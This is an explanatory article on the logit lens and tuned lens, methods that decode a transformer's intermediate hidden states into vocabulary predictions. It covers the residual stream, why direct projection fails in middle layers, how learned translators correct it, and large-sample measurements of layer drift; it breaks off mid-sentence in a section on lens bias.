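# Tuned-lens readings of a transformer's intermediate layers

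## How a transformer's hidden states can be read as words

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts what comes next in a text. It works in a sequence of steps called layers, often several dozen, and produces readable output only after the last one. The earlier layers produce only long lists of numbers. The logit lens and its refinement, the tuned lens, turn those numbers into words, and researchers use them to track how a prediction develops from layer to layer. It is less clear whether these readings also show what the model is computing at a given layer, or only what it will eventually output.

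### The residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-specialists inspect language models, notes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A model then looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, that vector has 1,600 entries and keeps this length throughout the network.

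Each layer then adds something to every vector. Attention heads move information between token positions, and they can only draw on the current position and earlier ones. Feed-forward units work on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe these units as transforming features and often retrieving facts. Neither kind of component replaces the vector it receives; its output goes on top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream, and say that components "read" from it and "write" to it. If $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ is everything the layer writes, then

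$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

Although the notation shows only $h_l$ as an input, the output of $F_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which its attention heads use.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus every write so far. A write stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to clear space, by writing the negative of what they read. The additive form also gives every intermediate vector the same shape as the final one, so any operation that accepts the final vector will accept an earlier one, though the result may be meaningless.

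### From the final vector to a prediction

Two operations turn the final vector into scores. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score called a logit, which is large when the normalized vector points along that token's column. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

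$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\text{logit}_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{logit}_k)}.$$

Suppose a model has two layers, no normalization and a vocabulary of three tokens ("Paris", "Rome" and "the"), and the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The embedding alone gives the three tokens logits of 0, 0 and 2. The first layer adds 1, 1 and −1, bringing the logits to 1, 1 and 1. The second layer adds 2, 0 and −1, bringing them to 3, 1 and 0.

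| Vector projected | Paris | Rome | the | KL divergence from final output (bits) | Perplexity if "Paris" follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 2.35 | 9.4 |
| After layer 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 (final) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.2 |

The last two columns hold the measures that most lens research relies on. KL divergence, $\sum_j p_j \log_2(p_j/q_j)$, measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$. It equals zero only when the two are identical, so the drop from 2.35 to 0.83 bits means that the first layer brought the reading much closer to the final output. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so a perplexity of 3 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among three tokens. If the model is about to make a mistake, a middle-layer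 reading that matches its output perfectly will have a KL divergence of zero but a high perplexity.

In the toy model, each write has its own logits, and these add up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "direct logit attribution" for projecting a single layer's write through $W_U$. In a real model, normalization complicates the sum because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Barez and colleagues treat the divisor as a rescaling factor for a given input, and the logits still add up as long as that factor stays fixed. But a reading of a middle layer uses a new divisor computed from that layer's vector, so the difference between two successive readings is not exactly the contribution of the layer between them.

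### The logit lens

The toy table already illustrates the logit lens, which applies the model's last two operations, unchanged, to an intermediate vector.

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this amounts to. If the last layer is layer $L$, the model's true logits are

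$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)\,W_U,$$

that is, the current vector plus everything the remaining layers will write, normalized and unembedded. Setting the sum to zero leaves the logit lens. So the reading at layer $l$ is the literal output of a cut-down model in which layer $l$ and all later layers write nothing.

Nobody trained that cut-down model to predict text. Training adjusted $W_U$ to work on final vectors, and did not directly push the middle layers to produce vectors that suit it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, warns that the readings can therefore be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. Its analysis uses only the last ten layers.

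### GPT-2 in 2020

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens under that name in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. A few months earlier, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had described a similar method. Kao, Wu and colleagues fed every hidden layer of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanked-out words, to BERT's output layer. The output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from each hidden layer, although it had received only the last one in training.

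GPT-2 predicts the following token, so its middle layers have somewhere to travel: the vector at a position starts out as one token and has to end up as a guess about the next. nostalgebraist took the 48-layer version and ran it on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At each position and every second layer, the post projects the vector onto GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and prints the top guess in a grid, with the input tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. (Strictly, the projection leaves out the learned scale and shift of the normalization.)

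The grid was surprisingly legible. Some very early cells held nonsense, but later layers gave guesses of roughly the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, often well before the final layer. After "an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), and later layers gave the correct continuation, "oregressive". After "model with 175", the real text had "billion". An early guess was "million", which was wrong but more sensible than the model's final prediction, a comma.

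A grid of top tokens leaves out most of each distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final top token at every layer. In most cases, that token already ranked near the top by the middle of the network. KL divergence showed a similar pattern, with the distributions approaching the final output fairly smoothly after one abrupt jump at the first layer.

The jump puzzled nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input, late layers to resemble the output, and a gradual change in between. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so projecting the raw embedding returns more or less the input token. But the plots seemed to show the input vanishing at once. In the post, nostalgebraist tentatively concluded that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately converting each token into a guess about the next one and spending the remaining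 layers refining that guess.

Readers of the post found a weakness in that inference. KL divergence is not a distance, since swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value, and a plot measured from the output gives little information about how far a vector has moved from the input. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the first-layer jump was still there but far smaller. Input tokens often ranked in the hundreds or thousands in later layers, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,257. Rare words seemed to be preserved best, although the fragments "G" and "PT" did not fit that pattern. The correction undermined the evidence that GPT-2 throws its input away but left the evidence for gradual refinement toward the output largely intact.

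A lens reads one position at a time, so it can miss information that the model holds at another position. In one test, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, followed by the start of a second sentence, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", so it plainly had access to the word, but the logit lens showed almost no sign of it at the final position until the last few layers. Later plots showed "plasma" strikingly well preserved at the position where it first occurs, and a likely explanation is that an attention head copied it from there late in the computation.

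nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while each layer rotated the vector into new coordinates, and then $W_U$ would produce meaningless output everywhere except at the end. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy to leave a vector as it is, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies do not force a middle layer to use the directions that $W_U$ reads, and the logit lens failed on several later models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the logit lens as a standard readout with a well-documented failure at middle layers. The tuned lens applies a learned correction for each layer before the same projection.

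### What a reading could be evidence of

Suppose that a lens, applied halfway through a model, puts "Paris" at the top. That could bear on any of three questions:

- What would the model say if it stopped here?
- What information does this vector contain?
- What is the model computing now?

Lincroft and colleagues introduce the logit lens by asking what the model would predict if it had to commit at a given layer. The logit lens gives the correct answer by construction, because its reading is the model's output with the remaining writes set to zero. But the situation is artificial. The real model always continues through its remaining layers, so a token that leads at layer 10 may be gone from the reading by layer 20.

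If a lens ranks "Paris" first on many prompts about Paris and not on others, the vector contains information that distinguishes the two groups. A word's absence from the lens output is much weaker evidence that the vector lacks the related information. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for information that has little effect on the output of $W_U$.

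A lens can predict a model's output correctly and still miss some of what the model is computing. To get from "the Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", a model might first work out "France", which doesn't appear in its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives another example, from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told the model to count to five and introspect deeply, and it counted. They read its middle layers with the Jacobian lens, which maps each layer's vector forward according to its average effect on the final vectors. The top words included "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the reply. A lens that reported only the upcoming numeral would have missed the model's apparent tracking of its own progress.

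A tuned-lens reading does not show whether the model uses what a vector contains. Testing that requires changing the vector and observing the effect. Lincroft and colleagues do this with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. At layer 20 of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower". When they copy this vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The vector as a whole evidently carried enough information to change the answer. The experiment does not show whether the change came from the part that reads as "France", the part that reads as "Paris", or something the lens did not pick up.

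When a lens reading from a middle layer closely matches the final output, the hidden state at that layer already holds enough information to predict that output, but the model may still be computing something else. To find out what it is computing, researchers have to intervene on the model or use prompts whose intermediate steps they know in advance.

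## Why the direct projection fails in middle layers, and how the tuned lens corrects it

The logit lens fails on the middle layers of GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Since both models can predict text, this is weak evidence that they have no prediction at those layers yet. The projection may be decoding the vector incorrectly. Belrose and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The projection may leave out a constant that later layers normally supply, a few very large entries may distort it, or the layer may encode its information in directions that the unembedding does not read. The tuned lens is meant to correct for all three.

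### A constant that the projection leaves out

Setting the remaining writes to zero is harmless if they average about zero over many inputs, but training doesn't push them to. Suppose the last few layers always lower the logit of "the" by 3. The final output is fine because training has made the earlier layers overshoot by the same amount. But a reading taken before those last layers puts the logit of "the" 3 too high at every position, which multiplies the token's odds relative to every other token by $e^3$, or about 20.

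Belrose and colleagues call a lens biased if the average probability it gives a vocabulary item over a dataset differs from the final layer's average for that item. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens is biased towards some items over others until the very end of the network.

Bias makes it hard to interpret a series of readings as a model revising its beliefs. A rational forecaster who knows that tomorrow's forecast will be lower should lower today's, so beliefs that respond only to new evidence don't drift in a predictable direction. Readings from a biased lens do drift predictably, at least partly because later layers add the constant that earlier readings lack.

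The repair is to put a learned vector $b_l$ where the logit lens has a zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l).$$

The best $b_l$ should be close to the average of the omitted writes, but may not equal it because normalization and softmax come afterwards.

### A few very large entries

Hidden states often contain a few entries, called rogue dimensions, that vary far more than the rest. These entries tend to be large in some layers but not others. They affect the logit lens because layer normalization divides the whole vector by its standard deviation.

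In a vector of 768 entries, the width of the smallest GPT-2, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, setting one entry to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 3.7. Normalization then shrinks the other 767 entries to roughly a quarter of their former size, and their contributions to the logits shrink too. The large entry dominates the reading if $W_U$ gives it any weight; otherwise, the reading becomes flatter.

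Conversely, if final vectors always contain a particular outlier, $W_U$ may depend on it, and a middle-layer vector without it will then give a poor reading. A constant shift cannot fully correct an entry whose value changes from token to token, but a matrix can, by scaling that entry up or down before the normalization.

### Directions that differ between layers

Even with the right average and no outliers, a layer may encode "worst" along a different direction from the one $W_U$ reads it from. The directions in which a layer encodes information are called its frame.

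Take a two-dimensional residual stream and ignore normalization. The unembedding reads "worst" from the direction (1, 0), "best" from (0, 1) and "the" from (−1, −1). At some middle layer, the frame is a quarter-turn anticlockwise from this, so a vector that encodes "worst" points along (0, 1). Let that vector be (0, 2). Projecting it directly gives logits of 0, 2 and −2, which favour the wrong word. A clockwise quarter-turn,

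$$A_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

maps (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the logits become 2, 0 and −2.

| Vector projected | worst | best | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), directly | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| (2, 0), after the turn | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

No shift could make the same correction. To put "worst" ahead of "best" for the first vector, a shift $(b_1, b_2)$ needs $b_1 > b_2 + 2$. But (−2, 0) encodes "best" in this frame, and putting "best" ahead of "worst" for that vector requires $b_1 < b_2 + 2$.

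The direct reading in this example is confident but wrong, and real readings can fail in the same way. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and in OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. One explanation is that the directions $W_U$ reads still encoded the input token, while any prediction being formed was encoded in other directions.

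Belrose and colleagues' main evidence that frames differ is that the pattern of variation in hidden states differs more between layers that are farther apart. This evidence is indirect because it concerns which directions vary and how strongly, not what they encode. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examines individual connections in a 12-layer model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2. Oskin scored what one component writes and what a later component responds to. When the writer was scored through the unembedding and the reader through its own layer's frame, the correlation between the scores was −0.02. When both were scored in the reader's frame, it was 0.28, which is modest but beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases.

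### Does the free choice of basis explain it?

Elhage and colleagues observed that the residual stream has "no privileged basis", meaning that its coordinate axes have no special role. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. Replace the vector $h$ by $hQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation, and replace each matrix $W$ that reads it by $Q^\top W$. Because $QQ^\top = I$,

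$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

and everything downstream stays the same.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* mentions the rotated basis and the lack of a privileged one in the same passage, but it does not derive one from the other. The passage therefore does not show that a middle layer could be in any basis, or that this is why $W_U$ can't read it.

The inference fails because the rotation has to be the same everywhere. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states the condition: the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation for the model to compute exactly the same function. The output head is the unembedding, so it rotates along with the middle layers. The logit lens then gives

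$$\text{Norm}(h_l Q)\,(Q^\top W_U) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U,$$

which is the reading it gave before.

This equation holds only if the normalization commutes with the rotation. RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean, commutes with rotations once its learned scale has been absorbed into the next matrix. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that RMSNorm allows only rotations combined with a uniform rescaling. Stretching some directions more than others would change the vector's length by an amount that depends on its direction, which would change the model's output. Layer normalization is slightly more permissive because subtracting the mean removes anything added equally to all entries.

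So if GPT-2's middle layers are readable, those of every rotated copy of GPT-2 are equally readable, and rotating BLOOM as a whole would not help. Rotation can explain the failure only if the basis changes between the middle layer and the end. Nostalgebraist argued that residual connections work against such a change. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests that they may keep a network's layers in a basis roughly aligned with the input embedding.

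A weaker version of the argument still holds. Training rewards a model for its final output, and many coordinate frames in the middle layers might serve that output equally well. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tested this on models with 125 million parameters by inserting a fixed rotation halfway through the network before training from scratch. A penalty during training kept the first half of the network away from readable directions. Twenty-five runs with thirteen rotations averaged 0.263 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 0.266 for unmodified models.

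Oskin also compared two unmodified models trained from different random seeds. Even after Oskin aligned their unembeddings, their middle-layer frames were about 90° apart, roughly the angle expected between unrelated frames. In these models at least, the output does not determine the middle frame, so training does not particularly favor one that $W_U$ can read.

Storing intermediate predictions in the directions that $W_U$ reads may even harm the model. Attention heads average vectors from several positions, so if those vectors carried predictions in these directions, the average would mix the predictions of different positions. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10° toward the directions that $W_U$ reads. This did 64 times as much damage to next-token prediction as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the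 ratio fell to 1.05. With averaging, a 40° rotation gave a ratio of only 16, because a rotation that large damages the model in any direction.

This experiment doesn't directly explain the feed-forward units. They don't mix information across positions, but their writes are just as far from readable directions through most of the network. Oskin's explanation is that they write where the content they work on already is. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

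Training can also force middle layers to be readable. Oskin added a penalty on the KL divergence between each layer's logit-lens reading and the final output, which trained the model to fit the lens. The angle between the middle layers' readings and the final output fell from 75° without the penalty to 15° at its strongest setting, but perplexity rose from 19 to 28. A penalty on the angle alone kept perplexity at about 19.5 but cut the effective number of dimensions that the middle layers use from about 25 to 14.

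### How layers that only add can change the frame

A layer cannot turn the residual stream outright, because it can only add to it. But addition is enough. In the two-dimensional example, a later layer can read the component of 2 along (0, 1) and write (2, −2). The −2 cancels the old component and the 2 puts "worst" where the unembedding reads it:

$$(0, 2) + (2, -2) = (2, 0).$$

More generally, a layer that adds $(R - I)h$ to its input $h$ rotates $h$ by $R$. Rotating $h$ by 90° in one step requires adding a vector about 1.4 times as long as $h$, while a 30° rotation requires one only about half as long as $h$. Several layers can therefore split a large rotation between them. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (2018), a theoretical paper on deep residual networks, gives an exact construction for linear layers in which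 each of $L$ layers does $1/L$ of the rotation and $1/L$ of the stretching.

Oskin describes something similar in the small transformer, whose first two layers erase the input token from the directions that the embedding uses and store it in other directions.

A later layer can also make the answer readable without cancelling or turning the stored content. If the toy example has a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, the model can store "worst" there as (0, 0, 2). The direct projection then gives each token a probability of 0.33. A later layer can read the third coordinate and add (2, 0, 0), leaving the original in place. The final vector is (2, 0, 2), which gives "worst" a probability of 0.87.

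Oskin found that the small models mostly reach their answers by adding new content to the residual stream rather than by rotating what is already there. Between layers 8 and 11, where the prediction usually forms, the best single rotation accounted for 38% of the change in the residual stream. About 64% of the later state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. The vectors also grew in length by a factor of 1.74, which a rotation cannot cause. The middle-layer frame did turn by about 29° per layer, but only within directions that the unembedding does not use.

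A lens cannot distinguish these two routes because it reads only the current vector, not what later layers do with it. Those layers may rotate the vector's content into the output basis or compute the answer anew, and a learned map can recover "worst" in either case. A working tuned lens therefore shows that a linear map can get from the vector to the prediction, but not that the model gets there by changing basis.

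### The tuned lens

Putting a matrix $A_l$ in front of the vector, together with the shift $b_l$, gives the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ the translator for layer $l$. The matrix can scale down an outlier, turn one frame into another, or copy content out of directions that $W_U$ ignores. The model itself stays frozen. If $p(x)$ is its final output distribution on the text $x$, the translator minimizes

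$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l(x))\big)\Big].$$

In the two-dimensional example, if the model's final output gives "worst" a probability of 0.87, the direct reading has a KL divergence of 2.2 bits from that output. The quarter-turn reduces the divergence to zero.

#### Why the target is the model's own output

Each translator is trained to match the model's final output rather than the word that actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because training on it doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has. Suppose a model is about to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A lens trained on real text would get a lower loss for "Canberra", and it could learn to produce that answer from any trace of the question in the hidden state. The reading would then reflect what the lens had learned about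 Australia. When the target is the model's output, the lens gets its lowest loss by reproducing the model's mistake.

That protection is limited, because the target penalizes a lens for using knowledge that the model doesn't use, but not for predicting an answer before the model has computed it. If a linear map can predict the eventual answer from an intermediate concept, training will favour that map, and the lens may show the answer at a layer where the model has computed only the concept.

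Often the vector does not determine the output, and the loss then favours spreading probability over the possible outputs. If half of the states that a lens cannot distinguish lead to "worst" and half to "best", the lens minimises its loss by giving each word a probability of 0.5. Such cases should be common in early layers, before attention heads have brought in the necessary information from other positions. In nostalgebraist's test, no translator could have recovered "plasma" before some information about the word reached the final position.

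#### The 2023 recipe

Each translator starts as the identity map, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, each on 262,144 tokens, for a total of about 66 million. The learning rate falls linearly from 1.0. Where they could, Belrose and colleagues trained and evaluated the translators on separate slices of the model's own validation data. Their code trains a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

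They also apply a weight decay of $10^{-3}$. Weight decay normally pulls parameters toward zero, and a translator with $A_l = 0$ would erase its input. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) points out how the published code avoids this. It learns a correction $W_l$ and computes

$$h_l + (W_l h_l + b_l),$$

so that $A_l = I + W_l$. Shrinking $W_l$ pulls $A_l$ back toward the identity, and the lens leaves a direction more or less alone unless changing it improves the match with the output.

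A more obvious approach would be to train a new unembedding for every layer, but Belrose and colleagues found that this needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often had worse perplexity. In the largest GPT-2, each new unembedding would also have 50,257 × 1,600 entries, or about 80 million, while $A_l$ has 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million.

Another option is to skip fewer layers. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-Neo with partial success, running the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before unembedding it. Belrose and colleagues combined this approach with trained translators for GPT-Neo.

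A linear map can stand in for dozens of nonlinear layers, perhaps partly because much of what a layer does is close to linear. Oskin found that in the small transformer, three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives. Belrose and colleagues also point to experiments on model stitching, in which researchers join the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. An affine map (a matrix plus a shift) at the join is enough to keep most of the performance, even though the two networks were trained separately.

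### Is the correction really a rotation?

The tuned lens's formula allows any matrix, although people often describe the lens as undoing a rotation. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the published code, describes representations as "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The vector $b_l$ corrects for the shift, and the matrix $A_l$ corrects for both the rotation and the stretching.

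A polar decomposition would separate them. It writes a square matrix as

$$A_l = RP,$$

where $R$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and $P$ stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes without turning those axes. Both come from the singular value decomposition: if $A_l = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$ and $P = V\Sigma V^\top$.

In the toy example, suppose that training had instead produced

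$$A_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand factor doubles the second coordinate, and the left-hand one makes the same quarter-turn as before. The vector (0, 2) becomes (4, 0), and the probability of "worst" rises from 0.87 to 0.98. The turn determines which word comes first, and the stretch only raises that word's probability. If the vector had two nonzero coordinates, an uneven stretch could also change the order of the words.

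For a trained translator, it would be useful to know how far $R$ is from the identity and how unequal the stretch factors in $P$ are. No published work seems to measure either for a tuned lens's own matrices. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) come closest in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained tuned-lens maps for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and used the singular value decomposition of each correction $W_l$ to find the directions in which the lens makes its largest corrections. They did not separate turning from stretching, which would require decomposing $I + W_l$.

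Other papers study the model's layers rather than the lens. *CAST* (2025) estimates a linear map for each layer and analyses its singular values, which measure how much the map stretches its input along different directions. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) aligns intermediate layers with a target layer using the best-fitting rotation (reflections allowed), so the alignment involves no stretching.

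If $B_l h_l$ is the best linear approximation to what a layer writes, the next vector is roughly $(I + B_l)h_l$. Oskin uses a polar decomposition of $I + B_l$, and its rotation part is the turn of 29° per layer. This rotation predicts where the directions for particular concepts will be one layer later with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Assuming that the directions don't change already gives 0.76, so the rotation improves on a fairly good approximation. The rotation comes from the asymmetry of $B_l$, since a symmetric $B_l$ would only stretch. $B_l$ is almost as asymmetric as a random matrix, perhaps because nothing ties the directions that a layer reads to those it writes.

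In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) examined the larger models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of first-order effects that small changes in the layer's input have on its output. They then scored how closely the input directions that each Jacobian amplifies match the output directions it produces. A symmetric matrix scores 1, and they report that a pure rotation scores about 0.016. Llama's early layers score about 0.04 and its late ones about 0.55. OLMo's middle layers score 0.95 before training and 0.65 after it, which suggests that models learn to rotate the stream during training and that the architecture does not force them to.

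Llama's early layers evidently both rotate vectors and stretch them very unevenly. Fernando and Guitchounts call these layers near-pure rotators, but that is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The largest stretch factor in these layers is about a million times the smallest, while in a true rotation the two are equal. In the middle layers, the ratio is still between 100 and 1,000.

None of this establishes what a translator does, since it only has to reproduce the final output and can ignore most of the computation in between. Even a polar decomposition of $A_l$ would probably understate the rotation, because weight decay pulls $A_l$ toward the identity. A better test might be to train a second lens whose matrices can only rotate, and compare its KL divergence from the final output with that of the ordinary tuned lens. If the two divergences were close, it would be fair to say that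 the logit lens fails because the representations are rotated.

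## Large-sample measurements of layer drift and lens accuracy

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested their lens on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens for each model, because a lens can do well on a single passage by luck. They measured how much the hidden states change from layer to layer and how closely each lens's readings match the model's final output. The models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. Researchers have since tested lenses on newer model families and on models that process images, and some of these tests use standards other than the final output.

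### Drift between layers

Measuring drift does not require a lens. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ records how strongly entries $i$ and $j$ of the vector vary together across tokens. They compared the matrices $C_k$ and $C_l$ of two layers with the formula

$$\frac{\langle C_k, C_l\rangle_F}{\|C_k\|_F\,\|C_l\|_F}.$$

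The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 when the matrices are proportional, so a layer doesn't count as different if its vectors are only longer.

In EleutherAI's Pythia 12B model, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the measured similarity between layers. Without those dimensions, two layers become steadily less similar the farther apart they are. The final layer often differs sharply from the layers just before it, which is a problem for a lens that decodes every layer as if it were the last.

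Outliers distort the measure. For example, suppose the vectors have three uncorrelated entries, and the first two swap variances between an earlier layer and a later one.

| Variances, earlier layer | Variances, later layer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 100 | 0.25 |
| 4, 1, 100 | 1, 4, 100 | 0.999 |

The swap is the same in every row. An outlier in only the later layer makes the two layers look more different, while an outlier in both hides almost all of the difference between them.

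Covariance can also fail to show a change of frame. If two directions have equal variance and the model swaps what they encode, the covariance matrix stays the same, but a lens trained before the swap will produce the wrong words. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they used the translator trained for one layer on another. Their transfer penalty is how much the cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rises above the translator's loss on its own layer.

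In Pythia 12B, the penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers. This makes a series of tuned-lens readings easier to trust. A change between two readings could in principle come from the separately trained translators rather than the hidden states, but this is less likely if neighbouring translators are nearly interchangeable.

The penalties were higher for pairs of layers with less similar covariance (rank correlation −0.78), which is decent evidence that the covariance measure picks up changes that matter for decoding. But both quantities also depend on how far apart the layers are, and any two measures that change steadily with distance will be correlated, so this result doesn't show that covariance drift causes the translators to fail.

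Unlike covariance similarity, the penalties depend on the direction of transfer. Moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them produced a larger penalty than the reverse, probably because the translator had learned to compensate for large entries that the new layer lacked.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the changes between layers improve the model's prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's write with the gradient of the prediction loss, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, so the writes tend to lower the loss. The effect was much stronger than chance, since only 5% of pairs of random vectors of the same size had a cosine below −0.0006.

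This supports the idea of gradual refinement, but the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. At 0.05, only 0.25% of a write's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could include intermediate concepts that lower the loss only after later layers use them.

### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-2.7B on the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even though they let it run the model's last layer before unembedding. The tuned lens produced them at earlier layers. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens tends to return the input token, often with very high probability on BLOOM. The evidence for this tendency consists of example grids, but the perplexities over the full sample confirm that the logit lens does badly on all three models.

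More recent work has found large differences between models in what the logit lens shows. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, applied it to ten models from seven families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2. They were testing DoLa, a method that tries to make a model more factual by comparing its final output $q_L$ with a logit-lens reading $q_P$ from an earlier layer. DoLa scores each plausible token by

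$$\log\frac{q_L(\text{token})}{q_P(\text{token})},$$

which favours tokens whose probability has grown the most. This helps only if correct answers gain on incorrect ones between the two layers.

Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the models they highlight, both had low probabilities until a certain layer and then rose together, so the early readings did little to distinguish them. With the best settings they found, DoLa improved accuracy at picking the single correct answer in two of the ten models, made no difference in five, and reduced accuracy in three. The first Llama model, on which DoLa's developers had reported their results, improved from 26% to 32%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

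Da Silva and colleagues could not explain why the models differ. One hypothesis was that a second stage of training on higher-quality text produces the late rise, but OLMo, a model with public training checkpoints, already showed it after 100 billion tokens, very early in the first stage. Architectural differences such as the number of layers or the vocabulary size did not account for it either. Gemma 2 9B was an outlier because its top token had a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Da Silva and colleagues note that Google trained it to imitate a larger model. Such a high probability in early layers does not necessarily mean that the model has made a prediction, since the logit lens assigned equally high probabilities to BLOOM's input tokens.

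The late rise may not mark the moment when a model settles on an answer, for two reasons. Da Silva and colleagues define the logit lens without the final normalization. If their code also omits it, some of the rise could come from vectors growing longer with depth, because longer vectors produce larger logits and more extreme probabilities. They also used only the logit lens, and a tuned lens might have found the answers several layers earlier. The differences between families would then partly reflect how soon each model moves its answer into directions that $W_U$ reads.

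### Bias

Belrose and colleagues put a number on a lens's bias by comparing two distributions over the vocabulary, each averaged over the whole dataset: $\bar q_l$ for the lens at layer $l$ and $\bar p$ for the final output. The bias is

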